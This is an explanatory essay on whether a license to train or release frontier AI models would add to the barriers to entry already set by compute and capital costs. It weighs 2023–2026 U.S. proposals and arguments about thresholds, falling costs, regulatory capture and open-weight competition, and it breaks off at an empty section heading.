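# Whether a License for Frontier AI Adds Meaningfully to Existing Compute and Capital Barriers

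## What a frontier license is and what the dispute is about

A frontier AI license is government permission that a developer would need before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. No American law requires one, though a Senate bill from December 2026 would. The idea entered American politics in 2023, along with the objection that a license might protect the handful of companies that already build such models from new competitors.

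One reply is that those companies hardly need the protection, because training a top model takes so much money and so many specialized chips that small firms stay out with or without a license requirement. The other side answers that the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so a license could keep firms out long after they could afford to compete.

### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

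A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far. The category moves as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. Some writers instead include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. Some of its authors preferred a definition closer to the first one, because they worried that including danger would force a regulator to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

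Another problem with a rule about training is that developers need to know whether it covers a planned model before that model exists, and nobody can reliably predict what an untrained model will be able to do. So proposals tend to use training compute, which can be counted. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers). People often confuse this with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

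Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold, and legislators have since written figures of that order into law. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, 30,000 chips would need about 14 weeks, and 100,000 would need about four. Newer chips are faster, so the same total takes fewer of them or less time. By this rough calculation, a 10^26 run would occupy a large data center for roughly one to three months.

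That figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Experiments, failed attempts and smaller test models come before it, and the computing for all of this together is called R&D compute. A legal threshold may count only one model's training, but the firm has to pay for all the R&D compute.

A threshold is the line above which a rule applies. Legislators can set it in FLOP, in dollars or, at least in principle, in capability. They can also choose between a fixed threshold, which stays at an amount such as 10^26 FLOP until someone amends it, and a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the current largest training run. Anderljung and colleagues mention a frontier-connected threshold that would cover models that use more training compute than any system already in use.

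### From disclosure to permission

Licensing is the strictest of several regulatory instruments. The least strict is disclosure, in which developers publish information about their models and how they test them, or give it to the government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Registration goes further by requiring developers to tell the government that they exist and what they are building, and to keep reporting. This gives the regulator a list of developers and what they are doing, but a registration rule alone does not let it refuse to list anyone.

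A government can go further than registration without requiring a license. It can order outside audits, set binding safety standards and fine firms that break them. A license differs from these measures because a firm must get approval before it acts, rather than face punishment afterwards if it breaks the rules. Regulatory delay therefore matters more to a firm trying to enter the market under a license, since it cannot go ahead until the license arrives, while a late audit review may just be a nuisance.

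Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two points at which a government could require permission: before a model's release and before its training. Medicines follow the first approach, since a company can sell them only after proper testing. The second is rarer in other industries, but they found examples such as experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them. They argue for the earlier point because a model can do harm before its release if thieves steal it, employees leak it, or the developer uses it internally without ever selling it. A training license might therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before the run begins.

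An entrant loses more if it is refused a license at release than before the training run, because by release it has paid for the whole run and cannot sell the model.

A government could also license each company once or license each model separately. The requirements could range from a light check of a firm's security to months of testing, so two people who argue about "licensing" may have quite different burdens in mind.

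### The proposals of 2023

The American dispute took shape on May 16, 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. His threshold depended on what a model can do, not on how much computing went into it. In his spoken remarks, as The Washington Times (2023) reported them, he referred to "licensing and testing requirements". Under questioning, he also proposed a new agency that could revoke a license.

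According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the U.S. Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When a company asks the government to require a license for its own product, people may suspect that it expects to get one and expects others not to. That suspicion doesn't show what a license would do, because a company could ask for a rule out of self-interest and be wrong about its effects, or ask sincerely and benefit anyway.

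The same testimony can also be used to support the opposite view. Altman told the senators that Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment gave OpenAI the "necessary capital and advanced supercomputing infrastructure" for its work. At the hearing, he pointed to the limited number of competitive GPUs, the chips developers use to train these models, as one reason the United States could set standards that other countries would have to take seriously. Scarce chips make a license easier to enforce, but they also keep firms out even without a license.

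*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023, written by people from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It was more hesitant about licensing than Altman had been. It supported licenses only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate, and warned that licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. It also warned that licensing could unintentionally concentrate power in the companies that held licenses. It called for rules that would not weigh too heavily on new entrants and suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations with the cost of compliance.

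Anderljung and colleagues left open whether training advanced models would continue to require large amounts of resources. Their scheme partly relied on this requirement, because a regulator can watch a handful of developers but not millions. They also wrote that better algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, would reduce the compute needed for dangerous models too. They raised this as a problem for enforcement and for the definition of a frontier model, but it is also a problem for competition. If a license is harmless to small firms because they lack the resources to train frontier models anyway, it stops being harmless once training no longer requires those resources.

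### Where the law stands in December 2026

No state or federal statute requires a developer to get a license to train or release a model. The three states with laws aimed at frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois goes furthest, since it will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies compared state and international rules up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that only the more modest state bills, close to what the industry already did, had become law. Federal officials did hold up some releases in 2026, but they used export controls and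 informal pressure.

Congress nonetheless has a licensing bill before it. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, with approval required before release, and compares it with two House proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal standards. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations, and the government could block a dangerous model.

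A government power to block a model's release is similar to a license, but the two differ when the government does nothing. A firm that faces only a blocking power can then release its model, while a firm that needs a license cannot. The word "license" in a bill does not necessarily mean that developers need one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included licenses, but a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) shows that they were for the independent organizations that check developers.

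None of these bills is near passage. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. They seem to have a mandate to do something about AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that it was still unclear what form this would take.

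### Two kinds of startup, and the question

Defenders of these bills often promise that startups have nothing to fear. In a press release for the FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, Congressman Franklin said the bill was aimed at a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators" in the rest of the industry. He evidently meant small firms, and for them the promise is easy to believe, at least for now. A company with twenty employees and a few million dollars will not soon use thirty thousand chips for 14 weeks. Most such companies build products on other people's models, and a license for developers of frontier models would not apply to them.

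But "startup" can also mean a new firm with a lot of money. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015, and Microsoft invested in it in 2019, 2021 and 2023. A company like that, with billions of dollars from investors and no frontier model yet, can perhaps overcome the capital barrier, which is all the money, chips and computing capacity a firm must secure before it can compete at the frontier. A license could then determine whether the company can enter. The promise about startups may therefore hold for small firms but not for new, heavily funded ones. Both are entrants, meaning firms that do not yet compete at the frontier but might. Incumbents are firms that already develop frontier models.

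A license adds to the capital barrier to the extent that fewer firms would enter, or firms would enter later or weaker, than if capital were the only barrier. It adds meaningfully if the missing or delayed firms would have made a real difference to competition.

The firms that matter for this test are those that have the money to train a frontier model, or soon will, but lack a license. Two familiar arguments therefore fail the test as they stand. One is that training a frontier model costs a fortune. That would keep many firms out regardless, but a license might still stop some of the others. The other is that a license costs millions and takes months to get. That burden doesn't change who competes if it falls on a firm that could never have entered.

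Whether licensing would make AI safer is a separate question. A license's effect on competition doesn't by itself determine whether it is worth having.

The comparison also depends on the date. A small firm that cannot afford a given training run in 2026 may be able to afford it in 2030. Whether the firm then needs a license depends on where the threshold is at that time.

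## The case that a frontier-only license adds little

If the threshold is high enough, the only firms that need a license are those that have already found the money for a frontier training run. This is the core of the case that a license would add little to the capital barrier. Most of the writers who make the case favor some regulation of frontier AI. They usually make it briefly, in reply to the worry about small firms, and none of them sets out every step. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

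1. A frontier license covers only developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more.
2. Developers of that size can bear the cost of the license.
3. Firms below the line need no license, so nothing changes for them.
4. A few entrants will grow until they reach the line, and the government can help them with the cost.

If all four steps hold, a license keeps out no firm that could otherwise have afforded to enter. Steps 1 to 3 are about firms that stay on one side of the licensing threshold. Only step 4 is about firms that cross it, and whether a license adds to the capital barrier depends on those firms. The argument's supporters have written least about step 4.

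### Only the largest spenders need a license

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes in detail a license modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. A developer would need approval before training any model above a large compute threshold, and again before releasing it. At the time, the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train. The report cites projections that a single model will cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, and concludes that an industry with many firms cannot exist at such costs.

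Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects even higher costs. If trends continue, he writes, a frontier run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, in a data center that draws as much power as a city of a million people. The cumulative investment would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thinks no start-up, academic group or open-source project could raise. A rule for frontier runs would then apply only to the largest technology companies and to developers in "compute partnerships" with them, perhaps five to ten firms worldwide.

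Belfield's projection suggests that a start-up could not pay for a frontier training run alone. It doesn't rule out a start-up with a rich partner, as OpenAI had in Microsoft.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten frontier developers in the United States alone. Their sample legal text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They take no position on what the law should require of these developers, which could range from disclosure to the kind of licensing that nuclear plants face. A trigger like theirs makes the first step of the argument true by definition.

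With a compute threshold, the first step holds only if frontier models stay expensive to train and the threshold stays close to the frontier. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if extra compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a lot, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. *Certified Safe* treats the aging of a fixed threshold as a "deep challenge", and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect fixed compute thresholds to eventually cover too many models.

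Outsiders also need to know the licensing threshold before they can tell who is above it. In 2026 the Trump administration began to control some model releases through what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so the public could not tell which models it covered.

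### Large developers can bear the cost

Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a developer spends on the model. He argues that a company makes only one or two frontier runs a year and plans each long in advance. It already assesses the risks as part of that planning, so sharing the assessment with the government would add little work.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a more demanding requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators have to approve one before they license a plant. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that following specific rules is often cheaper for developers than arguing a safety case, and gives them more legal certainty. They still think the costs "seem bearable", because only a handful of relatively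 well-resourced developers would face them.

The small number of developers could also make a license quicker to get. Buhl and colleagues and *Certified Safe* both expect a regulator with few applications to review each one faster. If they are right, the capital barrier makes the license less of a burden for firms that can afford to apply, because it keeps the number of applicants low. *Certified Safe* also expects approval to speed up with experience, as it did for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency was approving many more drugs by then. Most tests on an AI model also take far less time than a clinical trial.

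This step holds only if the cost is mainly money and is small in its effect as well as in proportion to the training budget. Delay is harder to absorb. *Certified Safe* concedes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so developers may tolerate very little delay, and it rates the added time and cost of regulation as another deep challenge. Even after all that improvement, a drug review takes 11 months, which would use up most of a one-year lead.

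Buhl and colleagues concede that a safety case adds the cost of better risk management only for developers that do not already manage risks to a high standard. By October 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models, and four had done so. A company with a working framework has already done part of what a license would require, while a new competitor may have to build one from scratch. This can be within reach of a young company, though, since one of the four was Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming.

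### Nothing changes below the line

Belfield says one of the main advantages of a compute threshold is that it spares everyone below it from the full regulatory burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending trigger would also leave smaller companies free to experiment, and they expect it to reduce the pressure toward market concentration that regulation can create. Anderljung and colleagues argue that small firms may also benefit because they can build applications on a frontier model with more confidence if its developer has to deal with its dangers.

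All of this assumes that the rule affects only the firms it covers. Dean Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, because of security fears. A small company whose product depended on Fable would have lost access too, even though it needed no permission itself. A license can also affect a firm well before it reaches the threshold, because investors who expect it to need permission in two years may take that into account today.

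The case also depends on the licensing threshold staying where it is or rising. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that very dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, might spread to models well behind the frontier. A rule for the largest developers would then not be enough. They think governments might conceivably turn to strict controls on using or even possessing such models, though they doubt these would work for long and see serious risks to personal liberty. *Certified Safe* would let its proposed regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it, so a small firm well below it today has no guarantee of staying there.

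### The few entrants that reach the line can get help

*Certified Safe* briefly discusses small firms and new entrants. It lists three ways in which approval could favor established companies: they might lobby the regulator for rules that suit them, the regulator might approve their products faster and ask for less evidence because it has dealt with them before, and small firms might be unable to afford the process. The report calls this a "shallow challenge", its mildest rating, arguing that few small firms would be covered and that subsidies and closer involvement by the regulator could solve the problem for entrants.

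The paper adds in parentheses that entrants may be more common than small firms, citing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which investors valued at $24 billion in May 2024. This concession is bigger than its place in parentheses suggests, because xAI is one of the new, heavily funded firms whose entry could depend on a license, and it hardly needs a subsidy to pay the fees.

A new firm's weakness would be its short record. Closer involvement by the regulator might make up for that, if the regulator has the staff and the will. But *Certified Safe* also suggests lighter requirements for less risky models, with a firm's history as one factor in judging the risk. An incumbent with several approved models could benefit from this in a way that a new firm could not.

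Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies, but they are less confident that the problem is easy to solve. They think even a competent regulator can end up strengthening incumbents, and they would have the government act against abuses of market dominance. Neither they nor *Certified Safe* says how much help entrants would need.

Belfield's scheme would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they complied with the regulation. This gives incumbents a reason to cooperate, but an entrant would have to satisfy the regulator before it could assemble the computing capacity for its first frontier model. The license would then be part of the capital barrier, so the argument that a license adds little could no longer assume that the barrier would exist without the license.

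Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, included a licensing regime in his 2023 framework for AI legislation. In Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), he worried that AI could bring a huge transfer of power to the biggest corporations "anyway", which is close to the premise of the case that a frontier-only license adds little. Even so, he said he did not want a regime that "only the major corporate players can comply with", because that would defeat the purpose. He had in mind something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails that a company had to accept to get its license.

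Hawley's version of the fourth step depends on a light license, while the version in *Certified Safe* combines a demanding one with help for those who struggle to meet it. Someone who wants months of testing before each release therefore can't rely on Hawley's reassurance and has to show that the help would work.

### If the line rises with the frontier

The argument is stronger with a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest training run. Belfield describes something similar when he writes that governments intend the 10^26 FLOP threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

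Suppose the law requires a license for any training run at least half the size of the largest so far. If the largest run costs $1 billion now and $10 billion in five years, a run at the threshold would then cost about $5 billion. A firm with $1 billion could train a model at least as large as today's largest without a license, as long as computing had not become more expensive. It could not afford to match that year's frontier, with or without a license. The license would affect only firms that could pay for one of the largest runs in the world, even as the cost of older capabilities fell.

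This fixes the first and third steps, which are weak under a fixed threshold. The fourth still matters because any firm that raises the $5 billion will need a license, though there should be fewer such firms.

A threshold that moves with the frontier works only if the law provides a way to move it, the government knows how large the largest training run is, and compute remains a reasonable guide to who is at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that compute will remain a reasonable guide. They point to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that was trained to reason before it answers. Its performance improves when it gets more computing time to work on a question, which training compute does not measure. If methods like this continue to drive progress, even a threshold that experts update regularly would, in their view, become a worse guide. They prefer a spending trigger partly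 because they expect legislators to have to change it less often.

The harder condition to meet is political. A government that adopts a license because it thinks models of a certain capability are dangerous would have to stop requiring one for those same models a few years later, when many more firms could build them. It might do so if it had learned by then that the models were safe, or if society had better defenses against them. Otherwise, its original reason for the license would lead it to lower the threshold to cover those models again.

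### If the license restrains incumbents

Another version of the argument is that a frontier license may hold back incumbents more than it shelters them, and could even help others catch up. The license at first covers only incumbents, so only they have to wait for approval, pay for it and risk a refusal, while their smaller rivals can keep working.

Events in 2026 give this some support. An executive order in June set up an officially voluntary testing program for frontier models. Ball, in the essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, called it an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The first models restricted after the order were Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which appeared to be available only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Both came from leading incumbents, and being an incumbent did not do much to protect either company.

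The same essay explains why delay is expensive for such companies, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). A frontier model has only a few months after its release before competitors appear and profit margins shrink, and every week spent waiting for approval shortens that period. Ball was criticizing the government's policy and did not claim that it would help new firms. But if the leaders lose weeks of their lead, firms behind them have more time to catch up.

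That requires the firms behind them to be free of the same delays, which is true only while they stay below the licensing threshold. An entrant with a model good enough to threaten the incumbents will probably need a license too. While waiting for approval, an incumbent can live on revenue from its older models, but an entrant may have nothing else to sell. The same three-month delay could therefore cost the incumbent more money and still do more damage to the entrant. This version succeeds only if smaller firms gain more from being below the threshold than they lose when they cross it.

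## The case that a license blocks later entrants

Opponents of licensing worry most about firms that cannot afford to train a frontier model today but will be able to train one just as capable in a few years. They argue that the license will then keep these firms out even though they have enough capital to compete.

### The argument from falling costs

Early in the American debate, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to nonproliferation, the idea that only licensed organizations should build state-of-the-art models, so that dangerous ones do not spread. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they expected better hardware and algorithms to keep cutting the cost of training a model with any given capability. They argued that more people would eventually be able to afford such a model than a government could police, so a license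 would delay its spread by a few years at most.

They gave two pieces of evidence, both now dated. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image classifier (a program that recognizes what a picture shows) to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. And Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of 2023, was trained on fewer than 400 chips over two months, at a cost they estimated at less than $1 million.

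The classifier example shows a cost falling over time, though for a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot. The Falcon example shows only that a good model was cheap at one point in time. Its cost is calculated in a footnote from the use of 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, at $1.44 to $4.10 an hour per chip, which comes to between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. The estimate therefore assumes a low price, which bulk buyers could usually get.

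Falcon was also far from the frontier. An A100 has about a third of the peak speed of an H100, so by the same rough arithmetic, the run took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A license with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 400 times higher, would not have covered it.

Narayanan and Kapoor used falling costs mainly to argue that nobody could enforce a license for long. They argued separately that if only a handful of companies are allowed to build state-of-the-art models, the companies already set to profit from AI will gain even more power over the market and the policy debate. Later critics combined the two arguments into a case that rests on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

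### The capital barrier shrinks and the license stays

Suppose a law requires a license for any model above a capability level that costs $1 billion to reach today, and suppose this cost halves every year. After five years it is about $31 million, which far more firms can raise. A firm with $50 million would then have enough capital to build such a model, but it would still need the license.

These firms would still be behind the frontier, which will have advanced and may cost more than ever to reach. So the license would block suppliers of models as good as today's best, at a time when the incumbents sell better ones. That could still matter a good deal to competition, because many customers would probably accept a somewhat less capable model at a tenth of the price, and having that choice limits what incumbents can charge.

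Falling costs also affect a FLOP threshold less than a capability threshold. Cheaper computing brings more firms up to either one. Better algorithms let a firm reach a given capability with fewer operations, so they bring more firms up to a capability threshold but may let a firm stay below a FLOP threshold.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that compute thresholds go out of date too quickly to keep exempting startups. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so benefits from lighter rules for them. They cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two years later, most commercial models exceeded that limit, and some open models had up to 670 billion parameters.

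Pause AI's threshold is a bit too convenient as an example, because it was already far below the frontier when the group proposed it. OpenAI's GPT-2 had passed a billion parameters in 2019. But Appenzeller and Perault also doubt that any regulator can update a threshold as fast as AI changes, a doubt that applies to better thresholds too.

Appenzeller and Perault object to thresholds based on training cost because that cost is hard to calculate and to assign to one developer. As a result, methods that make entry cheaper can trigger the rules. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a new one, so the large model's developer has already paid for most of the training. If a regulator adds the two developers' costs together, the newcomer can exceed a threshold even though its own spending was far below it. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built one model on Meta's Llama.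 They estimate that the final training run probably cost under $1,000 and all the research behind the model cost close to $1 billion. Careful drafting can avoid this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, for instance, counts what the developer itself spends.

### Exemptions end when a firm begins to compete

An exemption for small firms stops helping them once they grow. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an engineer's July 2026 newsletter on techtrenches.dev, calls such an exemption "real only until the startup succeeds". This claim holds whether or not costs fall. A frontier-only license doesn't apply to a firm until its models can compete at the frontier, so a startup first needs the license just when it begins to threaten the incumbents.

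Startups might respond to a license by staying small on purpose. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* predicted this in the week of Altman's 2023 testimony. It seems plausible for a firm that would gain little by crossing the threshold, but much less plausible for one that has raised billions of dollars to reach the frontier.

Appenzeller and Perault argue that startups raise so much money because training is expensive, and that spending it doesn't make them big technology companies. They estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, so a $100 million threshold could catch many startups if it counted those earlier costs too.

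Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has responded to the general charge that regulation shuts out competitors. He says Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he points to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs and for less capable models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). These exemptions answer the worry about small firms, but a firm that outgrows them is in the position that techtrenches.dev describes.

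A later entrant would face the same rules as the incumbents with less preparation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government relationships needed for a complex certification process, and predicts "a much steeper climb" for startups and open-source developers.

Kahn thinks the worry about competition is overdone, because San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite many rules that large chains probably find easier to follow. But the comparison understates the risk of licensing. In an industry with five to ten frontier developers, losing even one would noticeably reduce competition, whereas San Francisco could lose a few hundred restaurants and still have plenty.

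### Investors can see the license coming

Investors fund a young company for what it might earn years later. If they expect it to need a license by then, they may offer less money now, and some entrants will give up long before they apply. A count of rejected applications would miss these entrants and therefore understate the effect of the license.

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that unnecessary regulation deters potential entrants, and that a license would be an "insurmountable" barrier for many of them. But Zhang was discussing a license for chatbots in general, which a company would earn by showing that its system was fair and accurate. That conclusion does not simply carry over to a frontier license, which would affect a few wealthy firms rather than many with little money.

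In comments to the two federal antitrust agencies, the investment firm a16z (2026) warned more generally that "complex, unclear, or conflicting legal standards" can stifle competition. Investors are well placed to know what deters them, but a16z also has an interest in lighter rules. The United States has no frontier license, so nobody can yet measure how much funding one would drive away.

A license could help some new firms attract investment. If it keeps most newcomers out, the few that get one will have less competition, and investors may pay more for a company that looks likely to succeed. Investment might then concentrate in one or two well-connected entrants without the total falling much.

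### Whoever sets the threshold may let it sink onto rivals

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. Industry would provide most of its funding, and a model might eventually have to pass its tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Critics quickly asked who would control the definition of a frontier model.

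Techtrenches.dev objects that the leading labs would pay for the body and help design its first tests, which would give them influence over the threshold. They would not need to lobby for a lower threshold, because if the body raised it too late, more and more of their rivals would reach it as costs fell. This could happen without bad faith, since the labs would benefit from the delay and probably wouldn't hurry to fix it.

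Hassabis's text partly answers this argument by promising regular updates, exempting models below the frontier, and putting independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. The newsletter concedes that the standards body, not the labs, would formally set the threshold. A low threshold would also burden the incumbents, because more of their own cheaper models would need testing. They might accept that burden if their rivals found the tests much harder to afford.

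Hassabis models his proposal on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, which critics say goes easy on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that in the first year FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved it. This is evidence that FINRA is lenient toward existing members, but not that it keeps newcomers out. Some people who want stricter AI rules also worry about industry influence. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary, says the proposal is better than nothing but carries a heightened risk that the industry would capture the body.

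Critics cite other industries as evidence that licenses exclude new entrants. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between American cities, never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. But the board considered whether the public needed another airline, a test that a safety-based AI license would not normally include.

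Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer, cites a different precedent. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized three credit-rating firms for the purposes of its rules and published no criteria for others to qualify. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, from September 2026, Gomez points out that there were still three 25 years later, and calls the leading labs' plans a cartel. The SEC had recognized four more firms in between, so newcomers could get in, but mergers then brought the number back to three, leaving the market no less concentrated.

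There is also some evidence from AI itself. The Trump administration finished the framework for its voluntary testing program on August 1, 2026, and showed it to selected companies. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organizations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the White House to publish the framework. Companies that know what the reviewers will look for can prepare better than those that have to guess. Secrecy may improve security, but the government could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests.

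The leading labs have not waited for the government either. In late September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reports that the three companies were planning their own FINRA-style body.

The power of such a body would depend on what happens to a firm that fails certification. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, notes that almost every broker needs FINRA membership, so expulsion can end a firm's business. If federal law required certification to deploy a frontier model, an AI body could have the same power over developers. Frazier also finds that authority over brokers shifted over the decades from self-regulators to the SEC. A similar shift in AI would weaken the labs' influence over the threshold, but it would also add to the procedures and delays that entrants fear.

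### How a license could be unenforceable and still block entry

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a license would leave the industry to a handful of companies seems inconsistent with their other objections to licensing. They write that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement, and that falling costs will eventually let too many people train powerful models for any government to stop them. If that is right, it is hard to see how a license could keep other companies out.

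The best answer is that the license would bind only some developers. A company with American investors, employees and customers would have to obey it, and couldn't openly raise a billion dollars for an illegal training run or sell the resulting model to a bank. A criminal group doesn't need to sell to banks, and a lab abroad can train and publish a model under its own country's laws. As costs fall, more developers of every kind can afford to train, but only the law-abiding American ones would wait for permission. Falcon, for example, came from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, which would not have needed an American license.

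A license could therefore be both a weak safety measure and a serious obstacle to entry, and this problem gets worse as training gets cheaper. While training is very expensive, a government can watch the few firms that can afford it, but those firms face little new competition even without a license. Once training is cheap, the license stops more law-abiding entrants and fewer of the people it was meant to stop.

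An American license would have some force abroad. Hassabis's framework could apply to models from any country, and Kahn points out that a condition for distribution in the United States would cover foreign companies that want American users. But a license could not undo the publication of a model's weights. As techtrenches.dev puts it, the government could keep a foreign model from being formally deployed in the American market, but people elsewhere would already have the weights.

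This matters a great deal when strong open-weight models come from China. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones. In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equaled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI.

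A license is a heavier burden for an American entrant in this situation, because the entrant would have to wait for approval while its customers could download a Chinese model of similar quality. The delay would be a particular problem for an American developer of open-weight models, which appeal to users because anyone can download and run them immediately. techtrenches.dev gives Meta as an example, so a license could disadvantage even a very large company.

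David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, applies the same reasoning to the whole country. He expects long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Those rules show that China regulates AI, but they don't require developers to wait for approval before a release.

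The same Chinese models also weaken the claim that licensing would concentrate the industry. If American businesses are allowed to run them on their own computers, the incumbents would still have competitors even if American startups didn't get licenses. A license might then change who competes with the incumbents more than how much competition they face. A startup could adapt a Chinese model, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch. A license for large training runs would probably not apply to that startup, though a license for releasing capable models might.

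All of this assumes that the government leaves foreign open-weight models alone, but it might restrict them to enforce the license. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that real enforcement would require not only licensing but also restrictions on open-weight models, and even on paid access to capable ones. In July the administration announced an investigation into whether Chinese developers had stolen American companies' intellectual property, which could give it another reason to act. If it managed to keep Chinese models out of the American market, the incumbents would no longer have to compete with them there, and American startups could no longer build on them. A license would then protect the incumbents much more than it could by itself.

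## How a license and a capital barrier combine

Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about what counts as a barrier to entry, though people on both sides of this dispute use the term as if its meaning were settled. Under one of the two best-known definitions, the enormous cost of training a frontier model isn't a barrier.

### What counts as a barrier

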